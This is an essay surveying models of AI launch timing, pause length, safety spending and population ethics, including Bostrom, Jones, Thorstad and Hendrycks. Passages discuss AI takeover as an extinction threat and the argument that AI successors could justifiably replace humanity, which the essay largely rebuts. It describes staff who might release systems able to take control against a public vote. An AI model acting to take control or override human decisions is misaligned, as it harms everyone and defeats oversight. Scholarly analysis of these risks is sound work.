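Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a pause to Jones's model of an AI that people run for a limited time. Houlden assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year but carry an extinction risk of 1% a year. During a six-month pause, the economy grows at 2% a year and safety research lowers the later risk to either 0.95% or 0.9% a year. In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause reduces welfare because it delays the growth. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%.

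Houlden then looks for the best length of pause. When γ is low and the risk falls by about 10% a year, the best pauses include one of five years, which cuts the continuing risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which cuts it to 0.27%. Lower discount rates lead to longer pauses. This fits Bostrom's result for the case where life is much better after the launch, because in both models waiting delays an improvement that impatient people want soon.

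The original post concluded that a pause was rarely worthwhile, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code used to calculate the best pauses. The code had found local optima, which were better than similar pauses but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best in more cases. The original table therefore understates the case for pausing, though the six-month results come from a separate calculation.

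### How a launch could be put off for ever

All these models assume the planner will keep to her plan. But people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be something like 50% a minute to explain the hesitation.

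Suppose the danger from launching an AI system counts as a harm of 6 on launch day, and the benefits afterwards count as 10. A planner with this kind of impatience gives half weight to everything after today.

1. A year ahead, the launch looks like a cost of 3 and a benefit of 5, so she schedules it.
2. When the day comes, the cost counts in full and the benefit is still halved. The launch now looks like a cost of 6 and a benefit of 5.
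3. She postpones it for a year, which makes it look attractive again.

Someone whose preferences change over time can postpone the launch every year without ever deciding against it. A series of different people could do the same even if each of them is consistent. If those in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then their successors will want to wait too. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that could choose the date freely. One remedy is to agree in advance on a level of risk at which the launch will go ahead, though someone would still have to measure the risk honestly.

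Bostrom's formula does not have the same defect as long as safety research makes progress. A LessWrong commenter suspected that it did, because someone who recalculated the best delay each year might always get the same answer. But when a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year, the recommended delay falls from 9.4 years to 8.4. If research stalled, the recommended delay would stop shrinking, and the planner would need to recalculate with a lower s.

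### Objections to the timing models

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns what it leaves out. Haggstrom objects that it counts years of healthy life but ignores most of what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would reject the question rather than answer 20%, or even 1%. He also says that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

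Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the related point on LessWrong that a surgical patient decides for herself, whereas in Bostrom's model a planner decides for everyone. Bostrom replied that even a patient who makes the final decision needs an analysis of the risks, and that one can compare the consequences without saying who should choose. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom. If a launch needs people's consent, a favourable result can be a reason to ask for it but doesn't justify going ahead without it.

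Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom accepted that concern for children favours later launches, but said that concern for parents favours earlier ones. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, called the view that only existing people matter "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who held it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments use an even narrower basis in practice, since they care relatively little about foreigners or people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. He is right, and even modest concern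 for humanity's survival changes the results considerably.

The commenter who found the misprint calculated how much concern for future generations could lengthen the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, existing people do best when AI is launched after eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make later generations more likely to exist, they should wait 11 years. The same sacrifice would make every delay in Bostrom's main table at least four years. People who give future generations full weight could want to wait much longer still.

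Bostrom himself has doubts about turning his results into policy. A pause too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work might move to secret or military projects, or continue in less careful countries. Computing power might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly when it ended. One commenter objected that many of these points describe failed pauses rather than give reasons against successful ones. However, governments can choose only whether to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure has to count against the attempt.

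### An extra year or two

Early in 2026, Haggstrom criticized Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option. That September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. A delay of that length is well within the range in these models, but small changes in their assumptions can make it look too long or too short.

If the risk starts at 10%, the AI Impacts median, and falls by a tenth of its value each year, two years of waiting would reduce it to 8.1%. Bostrom's formula with no time preference implies that existing people should not wait at all, because 10% is already below his target of 18.6%. Replacing his mortality rate with the one implied by 170,000 deaths a day lowers the target to about 6% and lengthens the wait to nearly five years. Binder's rule, which considers only humanity's survival, implies a wait of 22 years.

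The value of waiting two more years also depends on when the wait comes. At the rates Bostrom assumes, two extra years before the system exists would reduce a 20% risk to 18%, while two years immediately afterwards would reduce it to about 10%. But the later pause is probably harder to arrange. If the leading company is only a few months ahead, it can't wait two years without falling behind, unless its competitors or their governments agree to wait too.

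## What future generations add to the loss

Most of the arguments about timing concerned people now alive. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, and they could vastly outnumber today's eight billion people. Philosophers who work on population ethics, which deals with lives that might or might not exist, disagree about whether these people never being born would be a loss.

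### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own:

1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars.
2. A computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain needs at most about 10^17, so the whole supercluster could run 10^38 human minds at once.
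4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second.

His lower estimate, which doesn't assume that a computer could have a mind, puts ten billion biological humans around each star. On that estimate, each second of delay loses over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

This looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of a year would lose a billionth of the total, while one percentage point less extinction risk would save a hundredth of it. A one-point reduction is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of failure, not the cost of delay. *Astronomical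 waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests "astronomical stakes" for the cost of failure.)

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that the value each adds doesn't depend on how many others there are, and that later welfare counts as much as present welfare. Bostrom says the loss would still be enormous if we relaxed these assumptions somewhat. But the length of delay worth accepting to reduce risk is much more sensitive to changes in assumptions. With a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay instead of 10 million. If instead humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, the same reduction would be worth about a century.

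### What delay costs the living

On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for people who exist anyway. Bostrom first supposes that none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then shorten each person's life by about 40 years, a harm he places in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would still be very important but would no longer outweigh everything else.

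Bostrom then allows for a chance that some of them could live that long, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put that chance below 1% because technological forecasts have such a poor record. If those people could live for a billion subjective years, and the later years were worth as much as the earlier ones, a 1% chance would be worth 10 million years. People who die before the technology arrives get none of this, so speed becomes important as well as safety. The reversal depends on extra years and wealth keeping their value, but Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money.

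If AI could have saved the 0.75% of people who die each year, a year's delay would lose roughly as many existing lives as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. On the impersonal view, with a billion years at stake, the same delay is only about as bad as an extra ten-millionth of a percentage point. People who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree by a factor of several million about how much a year's delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile.

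Some supporters of acceleration go further and argue that a government that holds back AI wrongs the people who die waiting. On this argument, a ban on AI would harm someone AI could have cured, just as a gunman harms a patient by stopping the surgeon from operating. They also object that once we count 10^23 potential people, everyone now alive hardly matters by comparison.

The surgeon comparison is flawed because an operation endangers only the patient. A dying man may have a right to try an experimental drug, but not to put it in the city's water supply. A failed launch would kill people who are alive now, so their claims count against haste even if potential people count for nothing. The argument does show that a government needs a good reason to delay, and that delaying without making anyone safer would be a serious wrong.

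How good the reason must be depends on the risk. *The standard case for delaying AI* suggests that someone who puts the extinction risk below about 15% has good personal grounds to favour speed. That threshold is close to the 18.6% target in Bostrom's timing model, but well above the 6% that follows from actual death rates.

### Whether creating happy people is a benefit

Many people think a couple who decide not to have a happy child have deprived nobody, because the child never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this kind of view in the 1970s, saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

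Another philosopher, John Broome, has shown that this neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have no child, a fairly happy child, or a different and much happier one. If adding a happy person is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, having no child is exactly as good as having either child. Having the fairly happy child must then be as good as having the much happier one, but having the much happier one seems better.

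The total view avoids this by adding up everyone's welfare, so that each happy life makes the world better. But it also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

| View | Is adding a happy life good? | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes, and more so the happier it is | A small gain in safety can justify a very long delay |
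| Average | Only if it raises average welfare | The quality of later lives matters more than their number |
| Critical level | Only if the life is above a set standard | An AI that improves lives is worth a larger gamble |
| Person-affecting | No | Speed can matter as much as safety |
| Person-affecting, but creating miserable people is bad | No | Preventing terrible futures can matter more than survival |

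The last view fits many people's judgments about having children. They see no duty to have a happy child but a strong duty not to have one who would only suffer. Applied to the whole future, the view counts the misery of later people but not their happiness, so future generations become a reason to worry less about extinction.

The critical-level view can also make someone less cautious. On Jones's curve with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and at most 7 with unlimited wealth. If the choice is between AI now and never, a trustee who holds the total view and assumes a constant population should accept a risk of up to one in seven. If a year of a later person's life instead counts only by the amount its worth exceeds 5, unlimited wealth raises its value from 1 to 2. The break-even risk then approaches 50% as later generations come to dominate the total, more than three times the limit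 under the total view.

Someone unsure which view is right might give the total view only a 1% chance. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still justify nearly 10 million years of delay, if we can measure both views' values in the same units, which is disputed. The doubt shrinks the total view's loss from delay and its gain from safety by the same proportion, and both remain so large that the person-affecting view hardly changes the result. Many people see it as a defect in the method that a view someone considers almost certainly false can largely determine the result.

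### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill generalize this reasoning. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options overall are among the best for the far future. Their reasons are that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, that some actions now can improve its prospects, and that few people are taking them yet.

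Suppose that 100 trillion people could live after us, far fewer than in either of Bostrom's estimates, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The spending would save a billion lives in expectation, at a dollar each, while the best health charities need thousands of dollars to save one. But the one-in-100,000 figure is a guess. If the same money lowered the risk by only one in a billion, each life saved would cost $10,000, and the health charity would probably do more good.

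Strong longtermism doesn't have to rely on the total view. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still try to improve the lives of those who will exist, for example by influencing the values of powerful AI systems. That person would pay more attention to how AI is governed and less to extinction.

### What a government should spend

Asking about a budget makes it easier to see how much future people matter in practice. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade.

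The analogy is loose, as Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was fairly short, and nobody chose 4% as the best amount. Covid also killed mainly older people, so a 0.3% chance of extinction would mean more expected years of life lost. But people stayed at home to protect themselves from an illness they might catch that week, which takes much less foresight than paying for AI safety.

The value of a life provides a firmer basis for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. At the usual American figure of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades if the money could eliminate the risk.

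Jones's model allows for the likelihood that it can't. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity faces the risk once. In the baseline:

1. The risk is 1% without any spending, and no amount of money can remove half of it.
2. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the other half, which would leave a risk of 0.75%. If s is the share of GDP spent in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.9s).
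3. Spending should rise until one more dollar of safety is worth no more than one more dollar of consumption. At that point s/(1 − s) equals the risk, times the value of remaining life in years of consumption, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes a 1% risk, a life worth 180 years of consumption, and a fall in risk of only 0.01 percentage points, which gives 1.8% of GDP. His full baseline gives 15.8%. He then adds future people equal in number to the present population and values each twice as highly as a living American, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. The first two rows below are his results, and the others extend his formula to more people.

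| Future people counted | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| As many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| 10 times as many | 49% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 times as many | 83% | 0.50% |

The selfish budget already removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove. Someone who counts a thousand future people for every person alive now would spend five times as much, but this would lower the risk by only another 0.17 points.

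Counting future people makes more difference to how much we should spend on reducing the risk when that risk is small. If the risk is 0.1%, selfish people should spend nothing, but people who count one extra generation should spend nearly 5% of GDP. The same pattern appears in Jones's ten million simulations, which vary the risk from 0 to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from zero to almost complete.

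| | No future people, risk up to 2% | One future generation, risk up to 2% | No future people, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Simulations in which nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the simulations even without counting future generations. Adding one generation has about the same effect as raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10%. A 10% maximum is not extreme, since it matches the median in the AI Impacts survey, though the survey's figure includes permanent disempowerment. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 72% of the researchers in that survey wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

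The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how effective the spending would be, because nobody has evidence of what a programme on this scale would achieve. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best selfish budget would be zero. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify", which seems easier to defend than 15.8%.

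Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no weight on future generations, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do. They also think longtermism would require extreme sacrifices that voters in a democracy would never accept. They therefore want longtermists in politics to argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce the risk almost as much as longtermist policies would.

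The table of budgets supports them, but only because Jones assumes that safety spending has diminishing returns fairly soon. If the most effective measure were a pause of several decades, longtermists would accept it, but people who care only about the living would often refuse. Counting future people therefore seems to affect how long to wait more than how much to spend on research.

Governments may neglect catastrophe prevention for reasons unrelated to future generations. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay from Normal Tech, cites a 2019 report estimating that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations made by several panels, perhaps because voters reward disaster relief more than preparation. The essay rejects both longtermism and the case for AI extinction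 risk, yet it agrees that the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes.

### If AI minds are successors

Concern for the far future does not necessarily favour caution. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential. A civilization of AI systems could count as such life, and the future people in his larger estimate are minds running on computers. If those minds matter, human extinction might not leave the future empty.

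*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that utilitarians who treat extinction by AI like extinction by asteroid are favouring their own species. It compares an AI takeover to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. The post accepts that the deaths would still be a disaster for the people who died.

How much this changes the decision depends on how close the successors' future comes to a good human one. In the earlier example, the AI would double welfare now, the alternative is for it to arrive safely ten years later, and the horizon is 1,000 years.

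| Value of the AI civilization, compared with a successful human future | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% |
| Half | 1% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99.5% or more | Any risk |

The trustee could stop worrying about extinction only if the successors would be almost as valuable as a successful human future. Commenters on the post doubted that they would be, because AI systems might not be conscious and might have goals unrelated to anything we value. The reply was that AI civilization could equally turn out better than ours, so we should suspend judgment.

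But suspending judgment doesn't make the two futures equal. If AI successors are equally likely to be worth as much as humanity or nothing, their expected value is half of humanity's, and the break-even risk is only 1%. It could reach 99.5% only if there were a real chance that they are worth more than humanity. And if AI minds could have lives that good, a surviving humanity could create them too. The comparison would then be between a future with only AI minds and one with both AI minds and people.

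The comparison with generations also leaves out how the old generation dies. Children don't usually replace their parents by killing them, and parents don't kill other people to make room for their children. A moral theory that permits killing eight billion people because happier beings will replace them would also permit one group of humans to kill and replace another for the same reason. Most people take this as a reason to reject the theory.

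### Hendrycks's warning

In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) argues that this reasoning makes utilitarians at AI companies a danger to humanity. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what utilitarians would choose if guaranteeing human survival meant giving up an enormous amount of AI happiness. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge. Utilitarian staff who saw this as a permanent mistake might release systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

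As evidence of influence, he lists personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. Critch's figures are his own estimates, not survey results, and ties to a movement are weak evidence that someone would risk everyone's life for it.

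Some people say such things openly. In Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton compares making AI to having children and says there is nothing sacred about humans. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says in the same article that the people who hold this belief are few but very influential. Sutton doesn't run a major AI company, and Hendrycks places him with those who value intelligence and fitness, not with the utilitarians.

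Replies in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the article, object that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to stay in control, since AI systems might feel nothing, might suffer, or might build a bad future. One commenter says that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted happy successors would have to solve alignment first. Another answers that an AI told to maximize its own wellbeing might do that very well and still wipe people out.

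The strongest objection is that Hendrycks considers impartiality mistaken because its conclusion is unwelcome, when impartial reasoning would once have been just as unwelcome to slave owners. He recommends Eigenism, a theory that weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to us. One objection to this theory is that a table in the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Eigenism might also give very little weight to people a thousand years from now. If so, it would protect humanity from replacement partly by making humanity's distant future matter less.

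The worry about a small group gambling with other people's lives doesn't depend on any of this. It applies equally to utilitarians who would risk extinction for AI happiness and to executives who would risk it for profit. Hendrycks wants the government to eventually block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, but a rule about who may authorize a dangerous launch would cover both groups without restricting anyone's philosophical views.

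### A future that falls short

Humanity could also survive and waste most of its opportunities. MacAskill argued in his 2025 essays *Better Futures* that improving the future if humanity survives may matter at least as much as ensuring its survival. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would achieve only 10% of its potential value if it survives. Eliminating the extinction risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best possible future. Making a surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, 36 times as much.

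That ratio depends on the 10%. The two gains are equal when the share of possible value that survivors would achieve equals the chance of survival. On Jones's curve with γ at 2, a year of life today already has 86% of the greatest value that wealth could give it. That is higher than MacAskill's 80% chance of survival, so someone who judged the future only by that curve would put survival first. But someone who thinks a great future also needs freedom, wise institutions or good lives for AI minds could agree with MacAskill.

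Writing for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that making AI go well takes much more than preventing it from killing everyone. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if it made AI no safer. With MacAskill's numbers, raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 11% is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. A pause could raise that quality if countries used an extra decade to agree on how to share power, but it could lower it if one country used the time to seize power.

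## Survival odds and predictability over the long run

Bostrom's claim that a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth 10 million years of delay assumes that humanity could last another billion years. Someone with no pure time preference might still give most of those years little weight, because humanity may not survive to see them and it may be impossible to predict how today's choices will affect them.

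### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad examines the odds of survival in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

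At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

One might expect that the greater the danger, the more it matters to reduce it. In this model that is false:

1. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same future again. Survival is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r.
2. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of survival by fr.
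3. The cut is worth fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more percentage points, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 50 years of human survival when the risk is 2% a century, and five years when it is 20%.

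Reducing risk is worth more if welfare rises over time, but still not much if the risk is high. Suppose the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 50 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half of one if it is 20%. If every century were instead worth the same as the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth less than one century.

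One mistake described in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about one in two million per century. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would barely lower that average.

A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, and it reduces the weight of later years just as pure time preference at that rate would. Some official discount rates include an allowance for extinction that works the same way. If AI would double welfare and the alternative is safe AI ten years later, the trustee's break-even risk is 1.1%, no matter how far ahead she looks. That limit is strict, but far above the one in 40,000 she reached by assuming a million safe years.

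Thorstad's result is also compatible with spending a lot on safety, because cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth ten years of life for all of humanity.

### A short time of perils

The most common reply is that the danger won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" after it becomes able to destroy itself and before it learns to control that power. Suppose this period lasts N centuries, after which the risk falls to a lower level and the future is worth V_safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

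fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by what that period is worth. Thorstad calculates the total, in centuries, for a one-tenth cut in a perilous risk of 20%:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
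|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the table both give 16.)

Great effort to survive a danger is worthwhile only if the danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a lot to survive it. If she faced the same danger every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

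Thorstad doubts that safety is near. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but it will probably become more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by uniting. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of humanity's stake in survival, so uniting could make survival at most 20 times as important to those in charge. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but a colony on Mars would do little to stop a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth. Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes.

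These are good reasons not to assume that the perils will soon end, but they don't rule it out, and even a small chance that the perils will end matters. Suppose the trustee gives a 90% chance to a permanent risk of 20% per century and a 10% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. The one-tenth cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. Weitzman's argument for low discount rates works in the same way.

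Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger. If the argument is right, much more depends on whether AI succeeds. Suppose dangers other than AI amount to 20% a century, and successful AI would lower the total to 0.1% without making life any better. Success would then raise humanity's expected future from four centuries to 999. If the alternative is never to have AI, the break-even risk is 99.6%. But each percentage point of risk at launch now shortens the expected future by about ten centuries, so making the launch safer is also far more important than in the constant-risk model.

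If the same AI would arrive safely ten years later, the break-even risk is only about 2.2%, the chance that something else kills everyone during the wait. If the other dangers amount to 2% a century instead of 20%, the break-even risk falls to about 0.2%. The hope that AI will end these dangers is therefore a reason to hurry only for someone who thinks they come mainly from something other than AI. A continuing risk from AI of 1% a century would also reduce the value of the future after a successful launch from 999 centuries to 99.

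### Whether growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's long-run chances of survival, even when it makes the near future more dangerous. Thorstad considers an early version of this argument one of the best arguments for a time of perils.

In their simplest model, the yearly extinction risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity must pass through two dangerous stages, one with a risk of 0.1% a year and another with 0.3%, before reaching a stage with no risk. Each dangerous stage lasts 50 years at the normal pace of technological progress and 25 years at double that pace.

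| Period counted | Chance of extinction at the normal pace | At double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (the minister) | 1% | 1% |
| 40 years (the nurse) | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| The whole future (the trustee) | 18% | 9.5% |

Faster progress brings the more dangerous stage into the nurse's lifetime but halves the time humanity spends in danger. Stopping would be the worst choice for the trustee, because a society that stays at any stage with some yearly danger will eventually die out. If no safe stage exists, extinction is certain at either pace.

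The model gives no reason to expect a safe stage, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger. New technology raises the danger unless she acts. At first people are poor and extra consumption does them a lot of good, so she spends nothing on safety. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so she gives up a growing share of consumption. The yearly danger rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

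Humanity has a chance of lasting only if γ is above 1, because only then the danger falls fast enough. If it isn't, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never gives up enough of it for safety, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ above 1, the same ceiling on welfare that made Jones's planner unwilling to gamble on AI makes this planner willing to give up consumption for safety.

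In their worked example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate and growth are both 2%, and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 more years before falling, and humanity's chance of surviving all of it is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. But it would also raise the risk over the next ten years from 1.1% to 1.3%, so the minister would count it as a loss.

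That gain is small compared with most estimates of AI risk. If AI provided the ten-year leap but had more than about a 1.1% chance of killing everyone at launch, it would lower humanity's odds of survival.

The result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. AI could easily speed up the design of pathogens before it speeds up defences against them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of directing research towards safer technology might be quite valuable if transformative AI could come soon.

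Danger may also come from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each new technology carries a fixed one-time risk, developing them faster doesn't change the total risk, but it raises the total if developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn. A planner who responds well can offset some of this added risk, because one safety measure, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, may cover many experiments at once. But when the danger comes only from new developments, stopping development altogether is safest.

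The assumption of a single planner may also fail. Thorstad points out that safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could keep the danger from falling. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, but they think the failure would have to outweigh a large benefit. Such a failure doesn't seem far-fetched, given how closely AI companies and governments are now competing.

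Thorstad's more technical objection is that danger came from consumption in the early version, while most pessimists fear technology. The 2024 version makes the danger depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. His asteroid example is harder to answer. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so safety research may create new dangers. The model assumes that people can always become safer by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Without that assumption, they can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. In Aschenbrenner's first version, from 2020, catastrophe might also be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and the returns to research soon diminish.

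In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that total risk is lowest at some rate of technological growth, which is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. Growth of 2% a year could be too slow for safety while the 30% some people expect from AI is too fast.

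### Effects that fade

Even if humanity survives, today's decisions may stop mattering. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* discusses research in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance about five years ahead, though it stayed somewhat above it. He knows of no comparable set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

His model concerns actions meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an action can lose its effect in two ways. The better state may come to an end, as when a later government repeals a good law. Or it may have come about anyway, as when another government would have passed the same law ten years later. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a yearly rate k, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−kt). Its expected value is:

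p × the sum over all future years of (value of the better state in year t) × e^(−kt)

Here p is how much the action initially raises the chance of the better state. If k is 0.1% a year and the better state is worth the same every year, the whole future counts the same as 1,000 years, just as it would with pure time preference of 0.1%.

Tarsney compares two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of extinction:

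1. Suppose that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by one percentage point.
2. Humanity will work about 10^16 hours in that time, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them.
3. The grant therefore buys two trillionths of the effort, and p is 2 × 10^−14.

He deliberately makes this far too pessimistic, because early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than average. If eight billion people lived on Earth for as long as humanity lasted, a grant with this p would do more good than the supplements only if nullifying events happened less often than about once every 60 million years. If the grant were a thousand times as effective, they would only need to be rarer than once every 60,000 years.

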